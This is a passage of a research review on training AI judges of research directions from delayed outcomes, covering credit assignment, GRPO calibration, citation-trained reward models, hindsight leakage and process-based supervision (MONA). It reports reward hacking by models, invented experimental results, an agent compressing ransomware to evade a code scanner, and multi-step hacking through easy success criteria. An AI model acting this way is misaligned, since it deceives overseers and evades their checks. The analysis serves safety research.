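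More data can offset this, but slowly. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes 1/(1 − γ)² a hundred times larger, and the agent would need 10,000 times as many samples to cancel the increase. These are worst-case bounds, so actual losses are usually much smaller.

Jiang and colleagues checked the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with γeval at 0.99. The agent's loss was lowest at intermediate values of γ. The best γ rose as the agent got more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with the largest data sets they tried. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate γ on data held back from planning, did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size. *POMRL* (2022) later reported that the best horizon also lengthens when the agent starts with better prior knowledge.

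The result does not carry over easily to research outcomes. In the random problems every action earned some reward at once, so an agent with a short horizon still had rewards to learn from. If a project's only reward comes at month 18, a monthly γ of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.000004 for a decision in the first month. The data would look less noisy only because the outcome would barely count.

An alternative is to plan over a short horizon with a different reward. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that a standard algorithm failed on a fixed-length control task when γ went above 0.99. Its method trains the agent on a learned substitute reward, designed so that short-sighted planning maximises the total original reward. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

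### Credit over a long chain of decisions

So far each outcome has depended on one recommendation. If AI agents also carry out the research, they make many later decisions about which experiment to run first, when to change the plan and when to give up. These decisions all affect the outcome and add noise to the credit for the original recommendation.

Suppose a project involves 17 monthly decisions after the first, and each adds independent random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the project's final value. Together they add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.41. To detect that one option for the first decision is better by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the estimated difference as before, the laboratory would need 136 outcomes for each option. With only one later decision, it would need 8 for each.

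*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, shows how quickly the problem grows. A model solving a mathematics problem writes about 500 to 30,000 tokens before it gets a reward, while an agent that uses tools may take 100 turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens. The simplest training methods give every token in the attempt the same credit, so a wrong tool call on turn 3 lowers the probability of the dozens of correct actions that followed it. An 18-month research project would involve a far longer chain of actions.

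A learned value function can remove the variance that later decisions add to the reward, which subtracting a baseline does not do. The function predicts the final reward from the current state of the project. The credit for a decision is the change in that prediction, which later events do not affect.

Using a prediction in place of the eventual outcome replaces variance with bias, because the prediction may be wrong. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that both bias and variance get worse with delay. Temporal-difference methods, which correct each prediction using the next one, need exponentially more updates to remove the bias as the number of delay steps grows. Monte Carlo methods avoid that bias by waiting for the final result, but the number of estimates affected by a delayed reward's variance can grow exponentially with the delay. *From Outcomes to Steps*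 (2026) observes that comparing individual actions remains difficult when a model has learned its value estimates from sparse rewards.

### Moving the reward to the decisions that earned it

RUDDER moves the final reward back to the decisions that caused it. A neural network learns from completed attempts to predict the final reward at every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction from the previous step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare this to a watchmaker deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. If the watchmaker knows the average delivery cost, they can add it to the repair cost and judge each repair without waiting for the delivery.

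Suppose the network gives a research project a 0.20 chance of success at the start, 0.50 after a good pilot study at month 6, and 0.45 at month 12. The project fails at month 18. The decisions before the pilot earn +0.30, those in the next six months −0.05, and those in the last six months −0.45. These rewards and the starting 0.20 add up to 0, the reward the project actually received. If the network's last prediction is slightly off, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference.

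Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, even when the network assigns credit badly, because the total reward never changes. The fixed total also means that an agent that makes a pilot study look better than it is earns extra reward at month 6 but loses it at month 18. This correction fails if the laboratory drops the project before month 18, or if a different model takes over and receives the loss.

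RUDDER redistributes delayed rewards so that, ideally, each decision's immediate reward includes all the later reward it is expected to cause, and the expected future reward is zero. Learning which decision is best then only requires averaging immediate rewards. In one artificial task, an agent could run from a bomb for small immediate rewards or go back to defuse it for a large uncertain reward at the end. RUDDER learned the better choice faster than every other method tested, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

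The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster than the comparison algorithm on 32 of them and scored higher on 29, with the clearest improvement on games with late rewards, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network struggles with very long sequences and that bad predictions can create misleading rewards.

The predictor may also assign credit to the wrong step. If a project's final report reveals whether it succeeded, the predictor can predict the result from the report alone, and it will credit the report instead of the decision in month 2 that made success possible. RUDDER avoids this by giving the predictor only the changes between consecutive steps.

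Later methods mostly simplify how they divide the reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward for every step so that the rewards add up to the final result, another that spreads the result evenly across the steps, and a third that fits the rewards of a random selection of steps.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) use no separate network in *RREDCoT*. Their method, which comes partly from the same group as RUDDER, cuts a model's reasoning into segments and measures how much each one raises the model's probability of producing a known correct answer and its reference solution. This takes little compute, but it requires a reference solution. They show that the method underestimates the value of reasoning that leads to other good solutions, and its estimates could become meaningless when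 many different solutions exist. This limitation may matter more for research than for mathematics, because a research goal may have several unrelated routes to it, while mathematics problems usually have one answer.

Other recent methods assign credit using what the agent already produces. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, relying more on the single-step estimate where the model's own output was less probable. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model name its critical turns when it summarises its work, then compares those turns between successful and failed attempts at the same task. This requires several attempts at each task, but a laboratory normally runs each project once.

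No method can recover the credit for an action if the records lack the information needed to determine it. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden coin flip decides the agent's action and the observed reward is always 1. The other action might have earned more or less, but the records would be the same either way, so no one can tell from them whether the action helped or did harm. Zhang also shows that returning to the exact state before a decision and trying both options gives an unbiased measure of the credit. A developer can do this with a saved copy of a software environment, but a laboratory cannot return a research team to what it knew in month 2.

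All of these methods also learn from completed attempts. RUDDER's comparison used 200 million frames per game, whereas the laboratory has 60 completed projects after three years. Redistributing the reward helps a model learn more from each outcome, but it does not increase the number of outcomes available to train the predictor.

### Overconfidence from dividing by the group's spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which does little harm when every answer is either right or wrong. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that the division makes models overconfident when they forecast uncertain events.

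Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can train a model to make overconfident forecasts. In a made-up example, a research project has a 20% chance of success, and a model gives two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the Brier score, the 0.1 forecast does better by 0.03 if the project fails and worse by 0.17 if it succeeds. Subtracting the group's average score gives it a reward of +0.015 in 80% of cases and −0.085 in 20%, for an average of −0.005, so training correctly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into +1 and −1, because there are only two forecasts in the group. The average becomes +0.6, so training now pushes the model towards 0.1. It would push 0.1 towards 0.05 in the same way.

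Dividing a group's rewards by their spread discards the size of the penalty for being confidently wrong, which is the only thing that gives an honest forecast the highest expected reward. Rewards lie close together when the expected result happens, so the division enlarges them, and they are spread out when the unexpected result happens, so the division shrinks them. Bereket and Leskovec found that the error reinforces itself, since the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident.

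The tests used simulated questions with known probabilities and real gene experiments. In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether disturbing a gene, for example by switching it off, would strongly affect a cell. The comparison included two algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and PPO subtracts the prediction of a learned value function.

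| Training method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the simulated questions, GRPO ended up giving every category either the lowest or the highest probability allowed. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The gene experiments are closer to research outcomes than most tests in this field, but their results were plentiful and already available.

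The same thing happened with real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *Future-as-Label*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. But some answers from the model trained without the division switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments, and the researchers had to add penalties for gibberish.

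The distortion can take other forms when there are more than two possible outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that the division can make the forecast too confident, too flat or wrong about which outcomes are likely, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. Removing the division is an easy fix, and a laboratory that trains forecasts on research results should do it from the start.

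### Outcomes or market prices as the training target

A forecaster can also learn from a probability instead of a result. The position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares outcomes with the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen. A price of 60 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens implies a probability of roughly 60%. The price has much less random noise than a result of 0 or 1, but it reflects any mistake the traders share.

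Lee and colleagues describe the choice with a small model of an event that passes through an intermediate stage. In terms of the laboratory, let π be the probability that a pilot study goes well, β the chance of final success if it does, and α the chance if it does not. The probability the forecaster should learn is

(1 − π) α + π β

If π is 0.4, β is 0.44 and α is 0.04, the expected outcome is 0.20, and a final outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. If the traders were accurate, a price set after the pilot would be 0.44 or 0.04, with a variance of 0.038. That price would be available a year earlier than the final outcome if the pilot took 6 of the 18 months. A price set before the project began would have zero variance in this example, but it would include any error in the traders' estimates of α, β and π.

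In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the best estimates came from early prices when there were few similar events and from outcomes when there were many. When the traders' shared error was larger, outcomes became the better choice at a smaller number of events. Intermediate-stage prices were sometimes better than both, mainly when there was a moderate number of events and the chance of reaching a good intermediate stage was hard to estimate. The researchers chose the noise levels to illustrate the trade-off, so the simulations do not show how many events real markets would need before outcomes became the better choice. For a direction with a 20% chance of success and traders who share an error of 0.05, outcomes become more accurate after 64 similar projects, and a laboratory may never have that many.

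Results from Polymarket support training on market prices where they exist. On 1,265 new questions, the market had a Brier score of 0.151 (lower is better), compared with 0.190 for the best model that Turtel and colleagues trained on outcomes and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Market prices would have been a better training signal than raw outcomes, at least until the model matched the market's accuracy. But a model trained to copy the market would have had little chance of surpassing it, so Lee and colleagues recommend using both signals. In one method they cite, a forecast counts as correct if it lies within 15 points of the market price on the side of the actual result. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would earn the reward.

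A laboratory has no market price for its internal projects because nobody trades on them. It could ask its researchers to bet, but a market with few participants is noisier, and the people who know most about a project can often affect its result. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the price with the model's own later forecast, since the model will have seen more evidence by then, but they add that this only works if the later forecast is accurate. The laboratory would therefore need to check an internal price or forecast against real outcomes before relying on it.

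Developers can also score more forecasts against each of the scarce results. Ye and colleagues had a model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates before it was decided, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The trained model's Brier score on new questions improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale for questions with several possible answers, and training on several dates worked better than training on one. A laboratory could ask for a new forecast every three months and score them all at month 18. The six forecasts would share one result, so they would teach the model less than forecasts on six separate projects.

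Turtel and colleagues showed their model each forecasting question only once, in the order the events happened. Repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned what had happened instead of how to forecast it.

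## Training on outcomes that are already known

A laboratory can avoid waiting for research outcomes by using ones that are already known. The literature records the results of many research directions, and a model can learn to predict those results from descriptions of the ideas. The laboratory can then freeze the model and use its predictions as a reward, which is available as quickly as a judge's verdict. The reward model's usefulness depends on the record of success it learned from.

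That record is far larger than any one laboratory's. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 training comparisons from 2.1 million papers. The laboratory would need about 18,000 years to collect as many at 40 choices a year.

### Learning which paper gets cited

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so they use the citations each paper has received so far. They compare pairs of papers from the same field and year, where one paper has significantly more citations than the other. Without this matching, a model could do well by recognising old papers, which have had longer to collect citations, or fields where authors cite a lot.

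The reward model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing and names the paper it predicts has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

In testing, the model sees each pair of papers twice, in both orders, and scores only if it is right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3%, so it must have chosen mostly by position. After training it scored 61.9%.

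The best result came from Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, which rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training. The test had only 1,000 pairs, so the 1.1-point gap is within sampling error, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Still, a much smaller model matched a frontier one, which matters for a reward model that has to score millions of ideas with little compute.

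In one example, the reward model compared two papers from July 2025, one proposing an algorithm for training language models and the other a way of generating synthetic training instructions. It correctly chose the first, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change often. This is a sensible argument about which paper others will use, but it does not address whether either method works.

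The training carried over to other tests. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, the 30B model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics and mathematics, though by less. The model trained on citations became better at predicting review scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with accuracy rising from 76.8% to 88.5%. The model still improved by 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely matched topics, so it had not merely learned to recognise famous authors or popular subjects.

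### Rewarding a generator with its win rate

Tong and colleagues then froze a smaller version of the reward model, with 4 billion parameters, and used it to train a generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea. It produces a group of G ideas for each paper, and the reward model compares every idea with every other. The reward for an idea is its win rate:

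r = (number of comparisons won) / (G − 1)

In a group of four, an idea that beats all three rivals scores 1, and one that beats a single rival scores 0.33. Each comparison has one winner, so the average score in every group is 0.5, whether the ideas are all excellent or all hopeless. This matters little in training, since GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. But a laboratory could not use the win rate to tell that none of its options deserved funding.

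The generator trained on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. Three stronger models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on whether its ideas or the untrained version's had more potential impact. The trained 30B generator won 81.5% of the time on 200 other papers from the same months and 83.0% on 200 papers from later in the year.

Much of this gain did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the original 4B model as the reward model, before any citation training, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons. Optimising against almost any AI judge probably teaches a generator to write proposals that AI judges favour. Citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points, and only this part could reflect better judgement of which research matters.

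### Predicting success for a stated goal

Two papers from the same field and year may have unrelated goals, but the laboratory usually has a goal and must decide how to reach it. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) argues that comparing papers with different goals lets a model rely on surface cues such as a topic's popularity. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from at most 0.32 citations a year to at least 40.

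The reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, reads a goal and an idea and predicts the class. It predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was within one class 90.6% of the time. However, each goal comes from the same paper as its idea, so the model never gets two ideas for the same goal. A paper on a fashionable goal may get a high label whatever its idea, so the model could learn to predict high labels from the goal alone.

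The generator first learned to reproduce the ideas in a separate half of the papers, which reduced the risk that it would exploit the reward model's memory of particular papers. It then trained on a reward between 0 and 5, depending on the class the reward model predicted. Three GPT models judged whether each new idea was impactful relative to the one in the real paper. By majority vote, they judged 30.7% of ideas impactful for the original model, 26.6% after imitation alone and 51.7% after training on the reward.

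*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used benchmark results, which are closer than citations to the success criterion that a laboratory might write down. Its dataset, built from leaderboards for language tasks, has 11,488 pairs of ideas, each with the benchmark's goal and a label for the idea that scored higher. Qwen3-8B, trained to output only the label, was right on 77.1% of test pairs, again counting only pairs that it got right in both orders. GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

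Performance fell sharply on 705 pairs from 2024 onwards in other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where the same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A model that chose an answer at random for each pair and kept it when the order was reversed would score 50%, so these scores are weak evidence of foresight. The cause of the drop is unclear because the test changed both the period and the field, and Mule and colleagues also used a different model to write the descriptions. The trained models did better on 1,750 pairs from an independent dataset, where the best scored 67.5%.

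Mule and colleagues also trained models to explain their choices, and these models hacked the reward. A correct answer earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and the format earned up to 1 more. One model stopped reasoning but kept collecting the format points. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. Another shortened its reasoning until it claimed that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both still chose correctly more than 70% of the time. Accuracy on known results therefore does not show that a model's stated reasons have anything to do with its choice.

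### How later knowledge leaks into training

Predicting a past outcome tests foresight only if the model does not already know the result. Suppose the laboratory asks a current model whether a 2019 proposal to build much larger language models was promising. The model has read years of text about how well that worked, so it can answer from memory. Training on the answer then rewards memory, which does not help the model judge a direction that nobody has tried yet.

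The description of an idea can also reveal later knowledge. Abstracts are written after the research is over, and one that reports a record result reveals part of the outcome. Tong and colleagues train on abstracts, so their model's accuracy probably overstates how well it would judge proposals. Extracting the idea without its results reduces this problem. Mule and colleagues checked every extracted idea in their test set against the original paper, corrected or removed those that still mentioned results, and found errors in about 8%.

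The split between training and test data can also leak outcomes. Kale and colleagues and Mule and colleagues each gave their training and test sets a similar spread of publication years. A model tested on a 2016 idea may therefore have trained on papers from 2020 that reveal which approach the field adopted. Such a split tests whether a model can fill gaps in a known history, which is easier than forecasting.

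A dated split guards against this by putting every test decision after the training period. Tong and colleagues use such a split in their 2025 test and report that the improvement persists on papers published after the release of the original models. But a paper from 2025 has had only a year or so to collect citations, so the test measures early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers are slow to attract citations.

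Turtel and colleagues, who trained a forecaster on questions from the betting site Polymarket, took stricter precautions. Every forecast in their test set was made after the last training question had resolved. They used OpenAI's o3 to find test prompts containing news stories that revealed later events, and discarded those questions. They also kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. A question about whether something will happen before December can close in June only if the answer is yes, so a set of all the questions closed so far contains too many yes answers. A laboratory's records may have the opposite bias. A project that began six months ago has a recorded result only if it ended early, probably because it failed, so the laboratory should include only projects that started at least 18 months ago.

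Strict dating brings back the delay that this approach was supposed to avoid. Suppose results take 18 months to arrive, and a laboratory trains a model that knows nothing after month 0 on the laboratory's own choices from the next 12 months. The last of those results arrives in month 30. If the laboratory then tests the model on choices from months 31 to 36, the last test result arrives in month 54, when the model is four and a half years out of date. The laboratory could start with an older model instead, but it would be a weaker judge.

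Another approach uses later knowledge in training but hides it from the model that makes the judgements. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that sees only a proposal and the literature of its time, and a teacher that sees what happened later and uses it to diagnose the student's mistakes. For example, if the student gave a high novelty score to a proposal that claimed novelty without evidence, the teacher might add a rule requiring evidence. Training changes only the student's written rubric, rules and notes, not its parameters. A screening step rejects any revision that contains an outcome or refers to something unknown at the time, and a revision must also improve results on held-out proposals.

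Hindsight helped the student choose between two proposals more than it helped the student score them. The student, GPT-5.4 mini, chose correctly 56.7% of the time without the procedure, 53.3% when the teacher saw only what the student saw, and 66.7% when the teacher had hindsight. All scores in this test are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 pairs. If so, the student got a net four more answers right when the teacher had hindsight than when it didn't. The average error in scoring a proposal on criteria such as novelty and depth barely changed, from 0.242 to 0.233. The reference answers came from language models that had seen the later evidence, not from real outcomes. Fan and colleagues also do not claim to control for what the student remembers from its original training.

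The procedure needs few examples and produces rules that researchers can read, so the laboratory could apply it to its own finished projects. Researchers could also spot any rule that merely encodes a past result, such as one that favours a technique known to have succeeded.

### What the published record leaves out

Citations measure how much other researchers used or discussed a piece of work. A paper can be cited often because it is correct and useful, because it introduced a convenient dataset, or because later authors are refuting it. Citation counts also depend on fashion, so a model trained on them learns what is popular in a field as well as what is useful to it.

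Fan and colleagues cite work by Gong, Li and Zhou, who used journals' publication decisions in the social sciences, rather than citations, to teach models scientific judgement. These decisions arrive sooner than citations, but they are made by editors and reviewers. A model trained on them therefore learns to imitate a panel of judges, though one that has seen the finished work. The citation-trained model did well on ICLR review scores, which suggests that many of the papers reviewers favour are also highly cited.

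Both records also omit most failures, because a direction that produces nothing rarely becomes a paper. In an invented example, risky projects succeed one time in ten and get 100 citations when they do, while safe projects succeed six times in ten and get 30. A model trained only on published papers would learn to favor the risky projects. With failures counted as zero, though, risky projects average 10 citations and safe ones average 18. Leaderboards also miss many failures, since researchers seldom submit methods that did badly.

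This is the same problem as the abandoned projects missing from a laboratory's records, though it is larger and harder to fix. A laboratory can log its own failures, but nobody has a list of the directions researchers tried and dropped. A laboratory could use the published record to learn what makes finished work influential, and its own log to estimate the chance that a project gets finished.

### Ideas that nobody has carried out

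Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out their generator's ideas, so the reported win rates reflect the opinions of other language models. The same is true of Kale and colleagues, whose three evaluators disagreed widely about how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 called 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 called only 19.9% impactful. Both ranked the trained generator above the original one. This supports the claim that training moved the ideas toward what AI judges prefer, but the figure of 51.7% is meaningful only for these particular evaluators.

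In one published example, the goal was to detect fake faces from several kinds of camera. The generator trained on the reward produced a detailed design and a claim that the design achieves state-of-the-art performance on two datasets with much less labelled data, but no one had run the experiment. Kale and colleagues present the idea as an example of the more concrete proposals this training produces. It is more concrete, but a debater that learned to invent results this way would be dangerous in front of a judge that could not check them.

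Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *TIGER*. They trained reward models on individual researchers' ratings instead of outcomes, then used each model to train a generator. They expected the generator to exploit the reward with polished writing, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of completed experiments. A frozen model therefore rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. A separate frozen judge deducts points for faults such as presenting expected results as established ones.

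Their reward models also show that AI opinions can be a poor substitute for human ones. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings correctly predicted about 75% of the other's preferences. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings scored between 46% and 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The comparison included only two people, but it casts doubt on generated ideas whose only support is a vote among language models.

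The two researchers also chose between ideas from the generator trained for them and ideas from GPT-4.1, an older model. One preferred the trained generator in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Choosing at random would produce 19 or more about 10% of the time and 17 or more about 29% of the time, so this human evidence is weaker than the evidence from AI judges' win rates.

The more important question is whether ideas that score well turn into good research. Fan and colleagues cite a study of the gap between ideas and their execution, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, as evidence that a model's overall judgement of an idea does not always predict the quality of the resulting research, and Mule and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the same study. Another approach is to compare generated ideas with what later happened in the field. Kale and colleagues cite *HindSight*, by Jiang, as an example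 of this kind of retrospective evaluation. Such comparisons can only score ideas close to something that somebody has tried, so they are least informative about the most original ones.

A laboratory could fill part of the gap itself by carrying out a random sample of the ideas its reward model rates highly and a similar sample of those it rates in the middle. If the two groups succeed equally often, the reward model is measuring something other than success.

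### Forecasting events that resolve within weeks

Event forecasting avoids several of these problems because the outcome is a fact, and many outcomes are known within weeks. Three experiments trained language models on such outcomes. The table gives the models' Brier scores before and after training (lower is better).

| Experiment | Training events | Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
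| Turtel and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter model | About 110,000, mostly machine-written | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price, 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label*, 32 billion | 5,120 | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained model of 235 billion, 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues, *ALPHABET*, 106 billion | 1,028 | 230 events from a benchmark | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |

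The last row is not comparable with the other two because it uses a scale for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771 on that scale. Metaculus is a website where people post and answer forecasting questions.

Training on outcomes improved the forecasts in all three cases. In *Future-as-Label*, it also cut the model's calibration error on the Metaculus questions from 0.218 to 0.104. Sampling seven forecasts from the original model and taking the median lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, so averaging out random errors does not explain the gain. The training questions covered July 2024 to January 2025 and the test questions began in February 2025. Ye and colleagues used a simpler safeguard against memory: they trained only on events after their model's release, which it could not have read about.

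None of the trained models is known to have beaten a crowd, and Ye and colleagues found that the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than their model's. But a less accurate model's forecasts can still contain information that the market price lacks. If the 14-billion-parameter model had bet one share on every Polymarket question, it would have made $52 after an allowance for fees, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1.

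Ye and colleagues measured how training changed two skills that matter for a judge, finding news and turning it into probabilities. They gave several readers the articles found by the original model and those found by the trained model. Every reader forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing evidence better, which is a judge's task in a debate where the debaters supply the evidence.

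Training on several dates per event also helped more with earlier forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging for research, where a judge has to forecast early, although no forecast in the test was made anywhere near 18 months ahead. The number of events needed is a bigger obstacle. Even the smallest of the three experiments used 1,028 events, and the laboratory would need 26 years to make that many choices of its own.

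### A trained predictor as the debate's judge

No published experiment appears to have used a predictor of this kind to judge a debate. A laboratory could collect past choices between two research directions whose results are now known, rewrite the proposals to include only what people knew at the time, and have debaters argue about each pair. The predictor would read each debate and assign a probability that each direction met its criterion. Its reward would be the negative Brier score against the recorded result. The laboratory would then freeze the predictor and use it to judge debates about new directions.

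Training on the debates matters because the reward models described above were given only titles, abstracts and short descriptions. A model that can rank two abstracts may not be able to make use of a critique. It may also learn to ignore the critique if the proposals alone are enough to predict most results. The debaters would then learn almost nothing from their rewards, as with a stubborn judge. The laboratory can check for this by replacing a critique with one written for a different proposal. If the predicted probability hardly changes, the model is not using the debate.

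Rewarding a judge with 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one teaches it to name the likelier winner every time. After enough training, the votes of a citation-trained judge would be nearly unanimous, so a good objection that lowered a direction's true chance of winning from 90% to 60% would not change the debater's reward. The event forecasters' scoring rules avoid this problem by rewarding accurate probabilities, and a laboratory could also apply them to citation or benchmark records.

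Debaters can leak outcomes even if the judge doesn't know them. If a debater's original training included text about how a past project turned out, it can argue confidently for the direction it remembers succeeding, and the judge learns that confident debaters are usually right. In a debate about a new direction, a debater can sound just as confident without knowing the result. The debaters in the training debates therefore need to know no more about the results than the judge does, which again means using older models or recent decisions.

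The predictor will probably also be less accurate on the choices a laboratory needs help with than its measured accuracy suggests. A laboratory is more likely to hold a debate about two directions that look almost equally good, but Tong and colleagues trained and tested on papers with clearly different citation counts. In the benchmark data of Mule and colleagues, the trained model was right on about 85% of pairs whose results differed widely but only 71% of the closest pairs.

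Once the predictor is frozen, training against it is another form of verdict training, with a judge that has learned from results. Debaters can still look for its errors, such as a bias toward fashionable topics, and checking the predictor against past results finds those errors only where debaters have not yet learned to exploit them. Rewriting speeches in a neutral style could remove some of the tricks, probably including the capital letters and claims of catastrophe that Bob used in the mathematics debates. Invented quotations and made-up benchmark scores would survive, because a rewriting model that preserves the content of a speech also preserves its false claims.

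## Rewarding foresight through approval instead of results

Research outcomes arrive late, depend partly on luck, and are few in any one laboratory. There is also a safety argument against training on them, even if they were plentiful. A model trained over many steps towards a distant result learns whatever actions produce the recorded result, including ones its overseers would reject if they understood them. The alternative is to train on approval, an overseer's immediate rating of how much a step improves future prospects.

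### What a model can learn from a distant result

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when Alice impersonated the judge in the mathematics debates. In multi-step hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient.

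Suppose an AI agent drafts the success criterion for a research project and then carries out the project. Drafting an easy criterion is not rewarded by itself, and weak research would fail a demanding criterion. But weak research that meets an easy criterion is recorded as a success, and training on that record reinforces both the weak research and the easy criterion. Someone who read only the criterion might see nothing wrong with it.

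Developers usually patch reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could fail with an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner of outgoing code catches the ransomware, but if the developers then train the agent against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

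Overseers may also be unable to tell a bad strategy from a brilliant one. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought it a blunder and understood its strength only after the game. A strange move that wins at Go is a good move because the rules define winning exactly. A research criterion is only a proxy for good research, so a strange plan that meets it could be a discovery or an exploit.

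Stuhlmüller and Byun made an earlier version of this argument in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning. Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system based on its final results. Supervising process means judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understand its parts and deployment plan, not because they have watched many similar telescopes succeed.

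One of the essay's examples, a business adviser, is close to the laboratory's problem. An adviser trained on outcomes would learn which product launches and hiring decisions later raised returns. An adviser trained on process would imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools before the results are known. A debate about research directions could be one of those tools.

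Ought gives two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. Tasks such as policy, long-range forecasting and alignment research offer few outcomes to learn from, and capable systems will eventually game whatever measure of outcomes they train on. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Developers will therefore be tempted to train on results wherever they have them.

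### Three training objectives

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a training method that makes process supervision precise, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats the two as names for the same idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximises the expected return, meaning the current reward plus all later ones discounted by γ. An action can therefore earn credit for something that happens many steps afterwards. The one-step objective keeps only

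r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent that trains on it has no incentive to set up a later hack, but it has no incentive to do useful groundwork either. MONA restores the incentive for groundwork by adding a second reward:

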